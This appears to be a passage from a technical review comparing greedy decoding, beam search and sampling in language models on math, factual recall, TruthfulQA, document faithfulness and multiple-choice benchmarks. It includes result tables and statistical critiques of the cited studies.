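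Shi and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on seven other chat-tuned models, and beam search beat greedy decoding in six. The gains ranged from 0.5 points in DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat to 7.4 in Vicuna-7B, which is built on Llama-2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest of the seven, scored 69.6% with greedy decoding and 71.0% with beam search. The exception was MPT-7B-Instruct, which solved fewer than 5% of the problems with either method.

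In a later comparison, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had less reason to favor beam search, because it was one of the baselines for their own search method. Their paper, *Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs*, tested six chat-tuned models on GSM8K with beam widths of 3 or 4. A separate experiment in the paper scored a single sampled answer from each model, drawn with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 15.

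| Model | One sample (%) | Greedy decoding (%) | Beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 20.6 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 1B | 24.5 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 3B | 77.4 | 78.2 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 1.5B | 42.2 | 44.1 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B | 83.7 | 84.2 | 85.1 |

Beam search raised accuracy in five models and lowered it in the 1B Llama model. None of the six differences reaches two standard errors by the unpaired formula. The two Llama-2 models gained 1.8 and 3.6 points, less than the 4.0 and 5.2 that Shi and colleagues found, but the prompts and beam widths also differed.

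Li and colleagues also tested two smaller benchmarks, MultiArith (180 arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). Beam search scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons on these benchmarks and tied in the other three. The MultiArith scores for the smaller Qwen model are hard to reconcile. A single sample scored 67.8% in one experiment, while greedy decoding scored 45.6% and beam search 48.9% in the other. The prompt or grading may have differed, so the single-sample column above is only a rough guide.

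Across the two studies, beam search beat greedy decoding in thirteen of sixteen comparisons on GSM8K with chat-tuned models. If the two methods were equally good, beam search would win at least thirteen about 1% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the comparisons use the same questions and two of the models appear twice. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole pattern to luck.

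The gains depend on how accurate the model already is. In the five comparisons where greedy decoding solved more than half of the problems, beam search changed the score by between −1.1 and +1.4 points, averaging +0.6. In the other eleven, the average gain was 3.1 points. This fits the expectation that search adds little when the correct step is usually the most probable one. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-7B, a base model, solved 53.2% of the problems with greedy decoding and 57.3% with beam search. A base model's probabilities are more spread out, so search may have had more alternatives worth keeping.

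Beam search can do much better on a task that suits it. *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025) describes a model trained to break a polynomial into simpler ones. The model predicted numbers, variables and operators other than signs with about 90% accuracy, but it chose between plus and minus almost at random. Beam search can keep several combinations of signs while the rest of the expression stays the same, and a beam of width 8 can hold every combination of three signs. Beam search clearly outperformed both greedy decoding and sampling. However, this was a specialized model rather than a chat model, and few word problems have uncertainty concentrated in so few tokens.

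### Greedy decoding against sampling

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters more in practice because commercial services usually offer both. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2025), Song, Wang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with plain sampling at temperature 1 in seven chat-tuned models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4-Turbo. They sampled each GSM8K and HumanEval question 128 times, and each question from the other tests 16 or 32 times. The table gives the averages over the seven models.

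| Test | Greedy decoding | Sampling | Models in which greedy decoding did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 74.9 | 71.1 | 7 of 7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 60.3 | 44.5 | 7 of 7 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 32.7 | 28.9 | 6 of 7 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 63.6 | 62.8 | 6 of 7 |
| MixEval (mostly short answers) | 76.5 | 75.8 | 5 of 7, with one tie |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 26.5 | 26.9 | 1 of 7 |

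Sampling lowered scores most on programming, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 58.5% to 31.8%. On GSM8K, the loss ranged from 0.7 points for GPT-4-Turbo to 11.5 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Song and colleagues attribute the small differences on MMLU-Redux and MixEval to the limited range of possible answers. Long solutions also give sampling more chances to introduce an error, and a single bad token can break a program.

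In one GSM8K question, Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class attended. He must attend at least six, so he can miss at most four. Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered 4 with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. Song and colleagues print four of the wrong answers (10, 1, 16 and 9), which look like the scattered errors that greedy decoding tends to avoid.

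The greedy solution was also unsound. It calculated a price of $6 per class and then subtracted that 6 from the ten classes, which happens to give the right number. GSM8K scores depend only on the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can count as correct under any decoding method.

Song and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size on greedy decoding's lead. In the Qwen2 family, the lead was 17.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 26.6 at 1.5 billion and 11.5 at 7 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, it grew with size, from 1.4 points at 6 billion to 3.7 at 34 billion. Shi and colleagues found a narrow spread in large chat-tuned models, but they tuned the sampling settings and Song and colleagues did not, so the two findings don't conflict.

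The repeated runs also show that a single sampled run can be misleading. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best and worst of the 128 GSM8K runs differed by 13.4 points. Greedy decoding beat the sampling average by 3.2 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.5 points, so about one sampled run in ten would have beaten greedy decoding. That standard deviation is larger than random token choices should produce. If the answers to the 1,319 questions vary independently, it can't exceed about 1.3 points at this accuracy. Presumably something else varied between the runs, or the random choices on different questions were linked. The spread was also larger than expected for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the model with the largest gap between greedy decoding and sampling on GSM8K.

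Song and colleagues tested whether the average score under sampling differed from the greedy score and reported extremely small p-values, even for GPT-4-Turbo's 0.7-point gap. Their test treats the greedy score as a fixed number. It shows that the gap on these questions is not due to random variation in sampling, but it doesn't show that a 0.7-point gap would appear on new questions.

Most of the loss disappears at lower temperatures. For the Llama-2 chat models on GSM8K, Shi and colleagues got their best sampling results at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5, scoring 0.7 to 1.8 points higher than with greedy decoding. Because these were the best of nine temperatures, leads of that size are weak evidence that sampling is better, but they suggest that it need not be worse. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports a similar result for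 versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialized in mathematics. Average accuracy with greedy decoding was always within 1.7 points of the average with sampling at temperature 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. In a reasoning model tested the same way, greedy decoding scored 12 to 18 points lower than sampling because it fell into endless repetition.

### Harder problems and newer models

Newer models have little room to improve on GSM8K, so researchers now prefer harder tests. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with beam search of width 8 on five sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and three other open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, beam search raised accuracy in all four models, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. On OlympiadBench, the gains were 3.5 to 6.5 points.

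Beam search did worse than greedy decoding in five of the twenty comparisons. Three of the losses were on AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems, and one was on AIME 2024. Each of these four losses was by a single problem. Even the gains on MATH500 are smaller than one unpaired standard error, which is about three points for a test of that size. The improvement across all four models is better evidence than any single gain.

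In *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3.5 models, the newest in these comparisons, and two older 7-billion-parameter models. Like Li and colleagues, they included beam search as a baseline for a new method. Their beam search samples sixteen continuations, each several tokens long, keeps the most probable partial solutions and extends those again. This combines search with sampling, and they compared it with ordinary sampling at two temperatures, not with greedy decoding.

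| Model | MATH500, temperature 1 (%) | MATH500, temperature 0.25 (%) | MATH500, beam search (%) | GPQA, temperature 0.25 (%) | GPQA, beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 19.8 | 34.2 | 39.8 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 44.4 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6 | 50.8 | 57.0 | 28.8 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 34.2 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 29.8 | 29.3 |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 added 9 to 19 points. Replacing low-temperature sampling with beam search added at most 6 more, and it made almost no difference for DeepSeek-Math. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, beam search scored 0.5 to 4.1 points lower than low-temperature sampling in all four models.

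Both Qwen3.5 models scored below 25% on GPQA, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions, probably because many of their outputs contained no answer that the grading program could read. The decoding method can change how often a model finishes in the expected format, so a difference in GPQA scores may have little to do with reasoning.

The choice of baseline also affects how large the benefit of search appears. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), a beam of width 1 means one random sample per reasoning step. Moving from width 1 to width 2 therefore widens the search but also reduces randomness, which can raise accuracy on its own. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on MATH500, beam search scored 9 to 24 points higher than sampling at temperature 1, but its difference from low-temperature sampling was only −0.4 to +6.2 points.

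## Direct comparisons on factual accuracy

Researchers use "factual accuracy" for three abilities that they test separately: recall of facts, such as a scientist's birthplace; resistance to common misconceptions; and faithfulness to a document that the user supplies, whether or not the document is correct. A decoding method can improve one without improving another. In chat-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, switching from greedy decoding to beam search usually changes recall by a few points in either direction and truthfulness on TruthfulQA by less than one point. Beam search has its clearest effect on faithfulness, but the evidence for that comes from an older base model.

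### Recalling facts

On FActScore, which measures the share of correct claims in model-written biographies, beam search scored highest of the fourteen decoding methods Shi and colleagues tested. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, 47.8% of claims were correct under beam search and 44.7% under greedy decoding. The six sampling methods scored between 44.1% and 46.8%.

Beam search had an advantage in this test, but avoiding randomness can't be the whole reason. Shi and colleagues conclude that deterministic methods, which involve no randomness, tend to invent fewer facts, and they suggest that random choices add errors. The scores give this explanation little support. Greedy decoding is deterministic, yet it ranked eleventh, behind four of the six sampling methods. The eight deterministic methods and the six sampling methods both average 45.2%. The deterministic average rises to 46.4% without DoLa, which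 did badly with this model because it failed to end its answers properly.

FActScore also doesn't measure how much a biography leaves out. A biography with three safe, correct claims scores 100%, while one with twenty claims, two of them wrong, scores 90%. A decoding method can therefore raise the score by making the model write less.

Ryu and colleagues compared greedy decoding with beam search of width 5 on three newer chat-tuned models, using FActScore and three sets of questions. FreshQA covers facts that change over time and includes questions with false premises. An answer fails its strict score if it contains any outdated or invented detail, while the relaxed score requires only that the main answer be right. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. For both, an exact match means the response is the reference answer and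 nothing else, while a looser score counts any response that contains the reference answer as correct.

| Test (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, greedy | Llama-3.1-8B, beam | Mistral-7B, greedy | Mistral-7B, beam | Qwen2.5-7B, greedy | Qwen2.5-7B, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
| FreshQA, strict | 30.0 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 25.5 |
| FreshQA, relaxed | 33.0 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 29.8 | 33.7 |
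| TriviaQA, exact match | 35.7 | 53.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| TriviaQA, contains the answer | 75.4 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 10.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| Natural Questions, contains the answer | 41.9 | 43.9 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 25.4 | 26.8 |

The paper swaps the labels on the two looser scores. An answer that exactly matches the reference also contains it, so the looser score can't be lower than the exact-match score, but the paper's printed scores for TriviaQA show it lower. The table above corrects the swap.

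The largest change is the Llama model's 17.9-point gain in exact match on TriviaQA with beam search, which is mostly due to answer format. Its answers averaged 3.9 tokens with greedy decoding and 3.0 with beam search, so beam search more often returned only the name, as needed for an exact match. When any response containing the right name counts as correct, the gain shrinks to 1.9 points. The Mistral model's answers were also shorter with beam search, and its gain falls from 6.0 points to 0.3 under the looser scoring. The Qwen model's answer length and exact-match score hardly changed.

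On Natural Questions, whether beam search helps two of the models depends on the score. It loses 2.4 points of exact match with Llama and 3.1 with Qwen, but gains 1.9 and 1.4 points on the looser score. Exact match is also very sensitive to the prompt. When Ryu and colleagues told the models to answer with only the entity or a short phrase, exact match under their own decoding method rose by 5.5 to 21 points. The looser scores are the better measure of recall, and beam search did slightly better on them in all six comparisons. But they are imperfect, since a response can contain the right name and still assert something else.

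The results on FActScore and FreshQA are mixed. Beam search lowered the Llama model's FActScore by 2.2 points and raised the scores of the other two models by 1.2 and 0.7, so the gain that Shi and colleagues found with Llama-2 did not replicate consistently. The largest change on FreshQA, 3.9 points for Qwen on the relaxed score, is about 1.5 unpaired standard errors on a test of 600 questions.

FActScore results can also vary a lot for reasons other than the search method. In a pilot run on 100 biographies, Ryu and colleagues switched off the special features of their method, which left little more than ordinary beam search. This stripped-down version scored 57.8% with the Llama model, 13 percentage points above beam search in the main comparison. The choice of biography subjects may well explain most of that gap, because models have much more information about some people than others.

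Work on error detection provides indirect evidence for beam search. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) describes a method that has a model regenerate the key facts of an answer and treats disagreement as a sign of error. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the method usually detected errors better when the facts were regenerated with beam search of width 5 than with greedy decoding. More accurate recall would explain this, but the experiment measured how well the method flagged false answers, not how many of the regenerated facts were true.

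High temperatures seem to harm recall, at least in base models. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), raising the temperature made the base model Pythia-12B repeat itself less when listing facts, but also produce more false facts and fewer correct ones. The paper suggests that random choices sometimes skip a correct fact in which the model has little confidence.

### How TruthfulQA elicits false answers

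In *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether models repeat misconceptions, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguish two causes of false answers. One is that the model has not learned enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). The other is that the model has learned its training text well, but the text contains the falsehood. They call false answers of the second kind imitative falsehoods. A model assigns them high probability because people often write them.

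A better-trained model should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods, which are false claims learned from human text, and the early results fit this. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3's output was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest's was that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions that had the same phrasing but didn't involve a common misconception, so odd wording is unlikely to be the main cause.

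To build the test, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest GPT-3. They randomly sampled several answers to each question and discarded the questions that the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 that they expected people and models to get wrong, without first trying them on the model. The full set has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories.

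This procedure doesn't guarantee that the most probable answer to each question is false. A question could stay in the benchmark if GPT-3 answered it correctly in some samples but not in others. The false answers that GPT-3, a base model, tended to give may also be improbable for a chat-tuned model today. TruthfulQA is still a reasonable place to look for shared errors, which search would tend to return, but a given model's mistakes on it may not be of that kind.

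An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. Researchers therefore also score whether answers are informative. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant's answers were truthful 94% of the time and both truthful and informative 87% of the time. A decoding method can therefore raise a model's truthfulness score by making its answers vaguer.

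### Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search on TruthfulQA

Greedy decoding did much worse than sampling in GPT-2 XL, a base model from 2019. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (Zhou, Keuper and Fritz, 2024) tested the model on open-ended TruthfulQA questions. Greedy decoding scored 33.8%, while plain sampling averaged 42.1% over three runs, a difference of 8.3 points, or more than three standard errors.

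Their results with top-p sampling follow the same trend. The score was 35.5% at a top-p of 0.57, 37.8% at 0.75 and 38.9% at 0.86. The more the method confined the model to its most probable tokens, the less truthful the answers were. This would be expected if GPT-2 XL assigns high probability to popular falsehoods. But random sampling also makes a weak model produce rambling answers, which may contain no false claims. Zhou and colleagues report a single accuracy figure, which doesn't separate truthful answers from evasive or irrelevant ones.

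Chat-tuned models show no such gap between greedy decoding and beam search. Ryu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers of their three models.

| Model | Truthful, greedy (%) | Truthful, beam (%) | Truthful and informative, greedy (%) | Truthful and informative, beam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.6 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.3 | 66.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 | 65.5 | 39.7 | 41.5 |

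All three models scored 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points higher on truthfulness with beam search. On 817 questions, that is a net gain of four to six truthful answers, which chance could easily produce. The answers were also slightly more informative, so the higher scores did not come from saying less.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) provides the most careful comparison of greedy decoding and sampling in a chat-tuned model. On all 817 questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave truthful and informative answers 61.1% of the time with greedy decoding and 62.1% with sampling at temperature 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for sampling's advantage runs from −1.6 to +3.5 points. Sampling did better on 61 questions and greedy decoding on 53, a difference of 0.75 standard errors by the paired formula. On TriviaQA and on HaluEval, a test of invented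 facts, the two methods differed by 0.6 points or less.

Sun did not test beam search, and the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.8 points. Temperature 0.3 is also close to greedy decoding, because a token that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes about ten times as likely at 0.3. The result therefore doesn't show whether sampling at temperature 1 would make a chat-tuned model more or less truthful.

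Changing the prompt had a larger effect. On 200 of the TruthfulQA questions, asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct for a chain of thought raised its score from 61.0% to 73.0%. When the prompt asked for brief thinking and a short answer, the model scored 75.0% with responses less than half as long as its usual ones under greedy decoding, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

The 12-point gain may be an overestimate. Asking the model to criticize and revise its answer raised its score by 12.5 points on the same 200 questions, but by only 3.1 points on all 817. Chain of thought barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, which went from 76.1% to 75.5%. On TriviaQA, chain of thought raised the Llama model's score by 5.6 points and the Qwen model's by 16.0, far more than the change in temperature did.

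Sun also showed that measured accuracy depends heavily on the model that judges the answers. One comparison tested greedy decoding against TRACE-LD, a small add-on network that adjusts token probabilities. With Llama-3.3-70B as judge, TRACE-LD scored 1 point higher than greedy decoding. It scored 3 points lower when the same judge had different instructions, and 21 points lower with Qwen-235B as judge. The greedy answers scored 59%, 83% or 70%, depending on the judge and its instructions. Ryu and colleagues used a single judge and found gains of less than one point for beam search, which could easily become losses with another judge.

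### Decoders that edit token probabilities

Some decoding methods try to make a model more truthful by changing its token probabilities before choosing a token. DoLa favors tokens that become more probable between an early layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge shows up in the later layers. It had raised a base model's TruthfulQA score by about 12 points, but all seven versions that Sun tried on Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored below greedy decoding, at 58% to 60% against about 61%. Contrastive decoding, which penalizes tokens that a weaker model also finds probable, mostly made the answers more cautious. As Sun increased its strength, truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but informative answers fell from 76% to 42%. TRACE-LD, another of these methods, scored 2.0 points below greedy decoding on the full test. No method of this type produced a statistically significant gain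 in Sun's tests.

Other studies also found little or no benefit from DoLa. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) found that it changed the rate of truthful and informative answers by 0 to 1 point in two Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model. Ryu and colleagues found larger losses, including a fall in truthfulness from 65.0% to 58.4% with Qwen2.5-7B. Sun suggests that these methods help chat models less than base models because chat-tuning already provides much of the same benefit.

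Ryu and colleagues propose a method that keeps beam search but changes how it ranks candidates. They identified a block of layers that matters especially for factual tokens. Switching the block off lowers the probability of names, numbers and answers much more than that of words like "the", and extreme drops are more common when the model is hallucinating. Their method trains a small network to predict this drop for each candidate token, then subtracts a penalty from the token's log-probability if the predicted drop is extreme and adds a bonus if it is moderate.

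With the Llama model, the new ranking raised FActScore from 44.9% under ordinary beam search to 67.2%. With Mistral and Qwen, it lowered the score by 0.3 and 0.6 points. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 3.6 points with Llama and by less than one point with the other two models. The share of Llama's answers that were truthful, whether or not they were informative, fell from 63.6% to 62.0%. A large gain in one of three models does not show that the method generally improves recall, but it suggests that how a search ranks candidates can matter more than how many it considers.

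### Staying faithful to a supplied document

Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, gave the base model Pythia-12B ambiguous factual questions, each with three Wikipedia paragraphs. Another model checked each sentence of the answer for support in those paragraphs and in similar passages from Pythia's training data. Each answer's score was the share of correct reference answers it contained.

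Stolfo then made the test stricter by giving zero to any answer with fewer than a minimum number of supported sentences. Scores fell steeply under greedy decoding and top-p sampling as the minimum rose. They hardly fell under beam search, and fell less with wider beams. Without this minimum, beam search could score lower than top-p sampling. It found fewer of the correct answers but also made fewer unsupported claims.

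Beam search produced shorter answers and copied proportionately longer passages from the documents, which helps explain this result. Copying is a safe way to stay faithful to the documents, and the tokens in a familiar passage are very probable. Shorter answers also more easily pass a test that requires every sentence to be supported. If each sentence independently has an 80% chance of being supported, a two-sentence answer passes 64% of the time and a five-sentence answer only 33% of the time.

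A supported sentence can still be false, because it can repeat a mistake in its source. The comparison covers only one base model and one set of questions. Stolfo found that instruction tuning also increased the share of supported sentences, so beam search may add less in a chat-tuned model.

Beam search doesn't help with every kind of source material. In *CLOSE* (2026), the image-captioning model LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 photographs. Its score for invented objects (lower is better) rose from 50.0 with greedy decoding to 53.8 with beam search of width 5. If this score is the percentage of captions with at least one invented object, as is usual, the increase is about 1.2 unpaired standard errors. This is weak evidence that beam search leads to more invented objects, but it doesn't show the benefit that Stolfo found with documents.

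*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven methods on translation, summarization, question answering, dialogue and image captioning. Beam search had the best average rank, but the scores measure how closely an output resembles a reference text rather than whether it is factually accurate. For example, ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, would score "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" as nearly identical. The dialogue questions came from a benchmark with a detailed grading scheme written by medical professionals, but the study did not use that scheme.

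Even on resemblance to a standard text, beam search's advantage over greedy decoding is unclear. Beam search outperformed three forms of sampling by a statistically significant margin, but not greedy decoding. With the best model for each task, it beat greedy decoding on summarization and question answering but did worse on translation, dialogue and captioning. Each task had only 100 examples. The study supports avoiding unrestrained sampling when an answer should resemble a standard text, but it provides little evidence about medical accuracy.

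### Does search entrench common errors?

Surveys of hallucination, the tendency of models to state invented facts, often warn about search-based decoding. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) says that beam search "may still entrench hallucinated outputs" when the most probable sequences are false. This must happen with some questions. Ryu and colleagues give an example in which the Llama model had to name the Northern European country with the best scores since 2015 on PISA, an international test of school pupils. The reference answer was Estonia, but greedy decoding and beam search both answered Finland, which was famous for its earlier results.

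If beam search often made models repeat more misconceptions, it should help less on TruthfulQA than on ordinary recall, or do harm. Averaged over the three models that Ryu and colleagues tested, it raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA by 0.6 points, compared with gains of 1.1 on TriviaQA and 1.4 on Natural Questions with the looser score. This order fits the prediction, but the gaps are too small to count as support. At a width of 5, there is no sign that beam search makes chat-tuned models repeat more misconceptions than greedy decoding does.

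Comparing beam search with greedy decoding can miss this effect, though. When a misconception dominates a model's probabilities, greedy decoding usually returns it too, as it did with Finland, so switching to beam search changes nothing. A comparison with sampling at temperature 1 would show entrenchment more clearly, because sampling would sometimes produce the true answer. GPT-2 XL shows that pattern with greedy decoding. For chat-tuned models, Sun reports TruthfulQA scores for sampling only at settings close to greedy decoding (temperature 0.3 and top-p 0.5), and Ryu and colleagues did not compare beam search with sampling.

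To test directly whether search entrenches common errors, researchers could sample many answers to each question, group them by meaning, and separate the questions on which one false answer dominates from those on which the false answers are scattered. They could then run greedy decoding, sampling and beam search at several widths on both groups. If search does entrench common errors, it should be less accurate than sampling on the first group and more accurate on the second. None of these studies sorts its questions this way, and average scores can hide a loss on one group behind a gain on the other.

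There is also no test of whether beam search reduces errors that follow from an early mistake. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes how a model that starts with a wrong answer goes on to make further false claims to support it. Beam search might prevent this by keeping an alternative opening until the model has written enough to show which is better. The researchers could not try it because OpenAI's service did not offer beam search. It might not work with narrow beams, since five continuations of a wrong "Yes" can push out the only "No" within a few tokens. The experiment is now possible with open models, but it would need questions on which the model's first words commit it to an answer, and a record of how long the correct opening stays in the beam.

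## Direct comparisons on multiple-choice questions

Some multiple-choice scores do not depend on the decoding method, because researchers often compare the probabilities of the options without generating any text. If the model answers with a single letter, beam search returns the same letter as greedy decoding, while sampling can return a different one, which usually lowers the score by a few points. Beam search and greedy decoding can disagree only when the model writes more than a letter, for example a chain of thought. In that setting, beam search with Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 2.4 points higher than greedy decoding on one commonsense test and 0.5 points higher on another, but chance could explain both gains.

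### Three ways to score the same test

In the simplest method, a program gives the model the question and the labelled options, then picks whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability as the next token.

Another method compares the full texts of the options. For an option of m tokens, *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a test of healthcare knowledge, uses the score

score = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)^(1/m)

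where each q is the probability of one token given the question and the option's earlier tokens. This ranks the options in the same way as length normalization at α = 1. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), the model sees only the question when the program scores an option's text, so it can't weigh the options against each other as it can when it picks a letter.

Both methods calculate the probabilities of given tokens without generating new ones, so the decoding method has no effect. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes this kind of scoring as "No sampling, fully deterministic". Papers may list decoding settings anyway. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) specifies a temperature of zero, but this doesn't affect its results because it calculates them directly from the model's scores for the four letters.

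In the third method, the model writes an answer and the evaluator extracts the model's choice from it. This is the only method in which decoding can affect the score. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses it for closed models, whose probabilities are not accessible, and compares option texts for open models. Decoding settings can therefore affect only the closed models' scores.

The scoring method can matter more than the decoder. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that scored the same base models on MMLU using slightly different prompts.

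| Base model | Letter probabilities (%) | Full option probabilities (%) | Generated letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 48.8 | 63.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 33.3 | 25.6 |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B on two of the methods and loses on the third. Letter probabilities and generated letters give similar scores because the prompts included five solved examples, which taught the models to reply with a letter.

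### Answers of a single letter

Greedy decoding and beam search choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when the model outputs only a letter. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Greedy decoding returns A. Beam search of width 3 keeps A and two other letters, then returns the most probable of the three, which is also A. The same holds at any width, and length normalization changes nothing because every answer has one token. If the model can continue after the letter, beam search also compares the continuations and may choose a different letter.

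Sampling returns the correct answer, A, in 60% of runs at temperature 1 and 86% at temperature 0.5. If B were correct instead, greedy decoding and beam search would be wrong every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would be right in 20% of runs.

Whether greedy decoding or sampling scores higher on a whole test depends on how often the most probable letter is correct. Suppose the model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on many questions, and each letter is correct as often as its probability indicates. Greedy decoding is right on 60% of the questions, and sampling is right on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 42%.

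### The calibration argument for greedy decoding

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are correct. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, extend the argument to models that are only roughly calibrated. They measure calibration error as the average gap between the probability the model gives its chosen answer and the true probability that this answer is correct. Greedy decoding's accuracy is at least its average confidence minus its calibration error. Sampling's accuracy is at most its average confidence plus its calibration error. Greedy decoding is therefore at least as accurate if

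C(greedy) − C(sampling) ≥ E(greedy) + E(sampling)

where C is average confidence and E is calibration error. In the example with four letters, the difference in confidence is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18. With errors of 0.05 and 0.08, greedy decoding would be right at least 55% of the time and sampling at most 50%. Greedy decoding can still be better when the condition fails. The theorem also offers an alternative condition, but the algebra shows that it can hold only if the model is always certain and always right.

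The published check of the main condition is unconvincing. Chen and colleagues estimated the left side minus the right side on 200 questions about charts, and reported positive values for top-k sampling with k from 2 to 5. These values can't be correct for top-k sampling at temperature 1. If the top answer has probability q, sampling returns it at least a fraction q of the time, and otherwise the loss of confidence is at most q. The average loss is then at most q(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.25, but the reported value for k = 5 is 0.275 even after subtracting the errors. The value for k = 1 implies a calibration error of about 0.27 for greedy decoding, which is already above 0.25, so the condition fails on these questions. The calculation may have compared the top answer with the k-th most probable one.

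The case for greedy decoding rests on fairly clear test results. The models answered questions about images without a chain of thought. MMMU and BLINK are both multiple-choice; MMMU contains university-level questions, and BLINK tests visual perception. ChartQA questions are about charts and have short answers, mostly numbers. The table compares greedy decoding with plain sampling at temperature 1, averaged over four runs.

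| Model | MMMU, greedy (%) | MMMU, sampling (%) | BLINK, greedy (%) | BLINK, sampling (%) | ChartQA, greedy (%) | ChartQA, sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.4 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 28.4 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 45.7 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.8 | 32.9 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 19.7 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling without truncation in all nine comparisons, by 1.2 to 7.0 points. Truncating the probabilities before sampling reduced some of these losses, but top-p sampling beat greedy decoding only once, by 0.9 points with LLaVA on MMMU. LLaVA was the worst calibrated of the three models for its top answers. Sampling at a low temperature removed most of the loss. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MMMU, sampling runs at temperature 0.3 scored between 43.6% and 45.4%, compared with 45.4% for greedy decoding.

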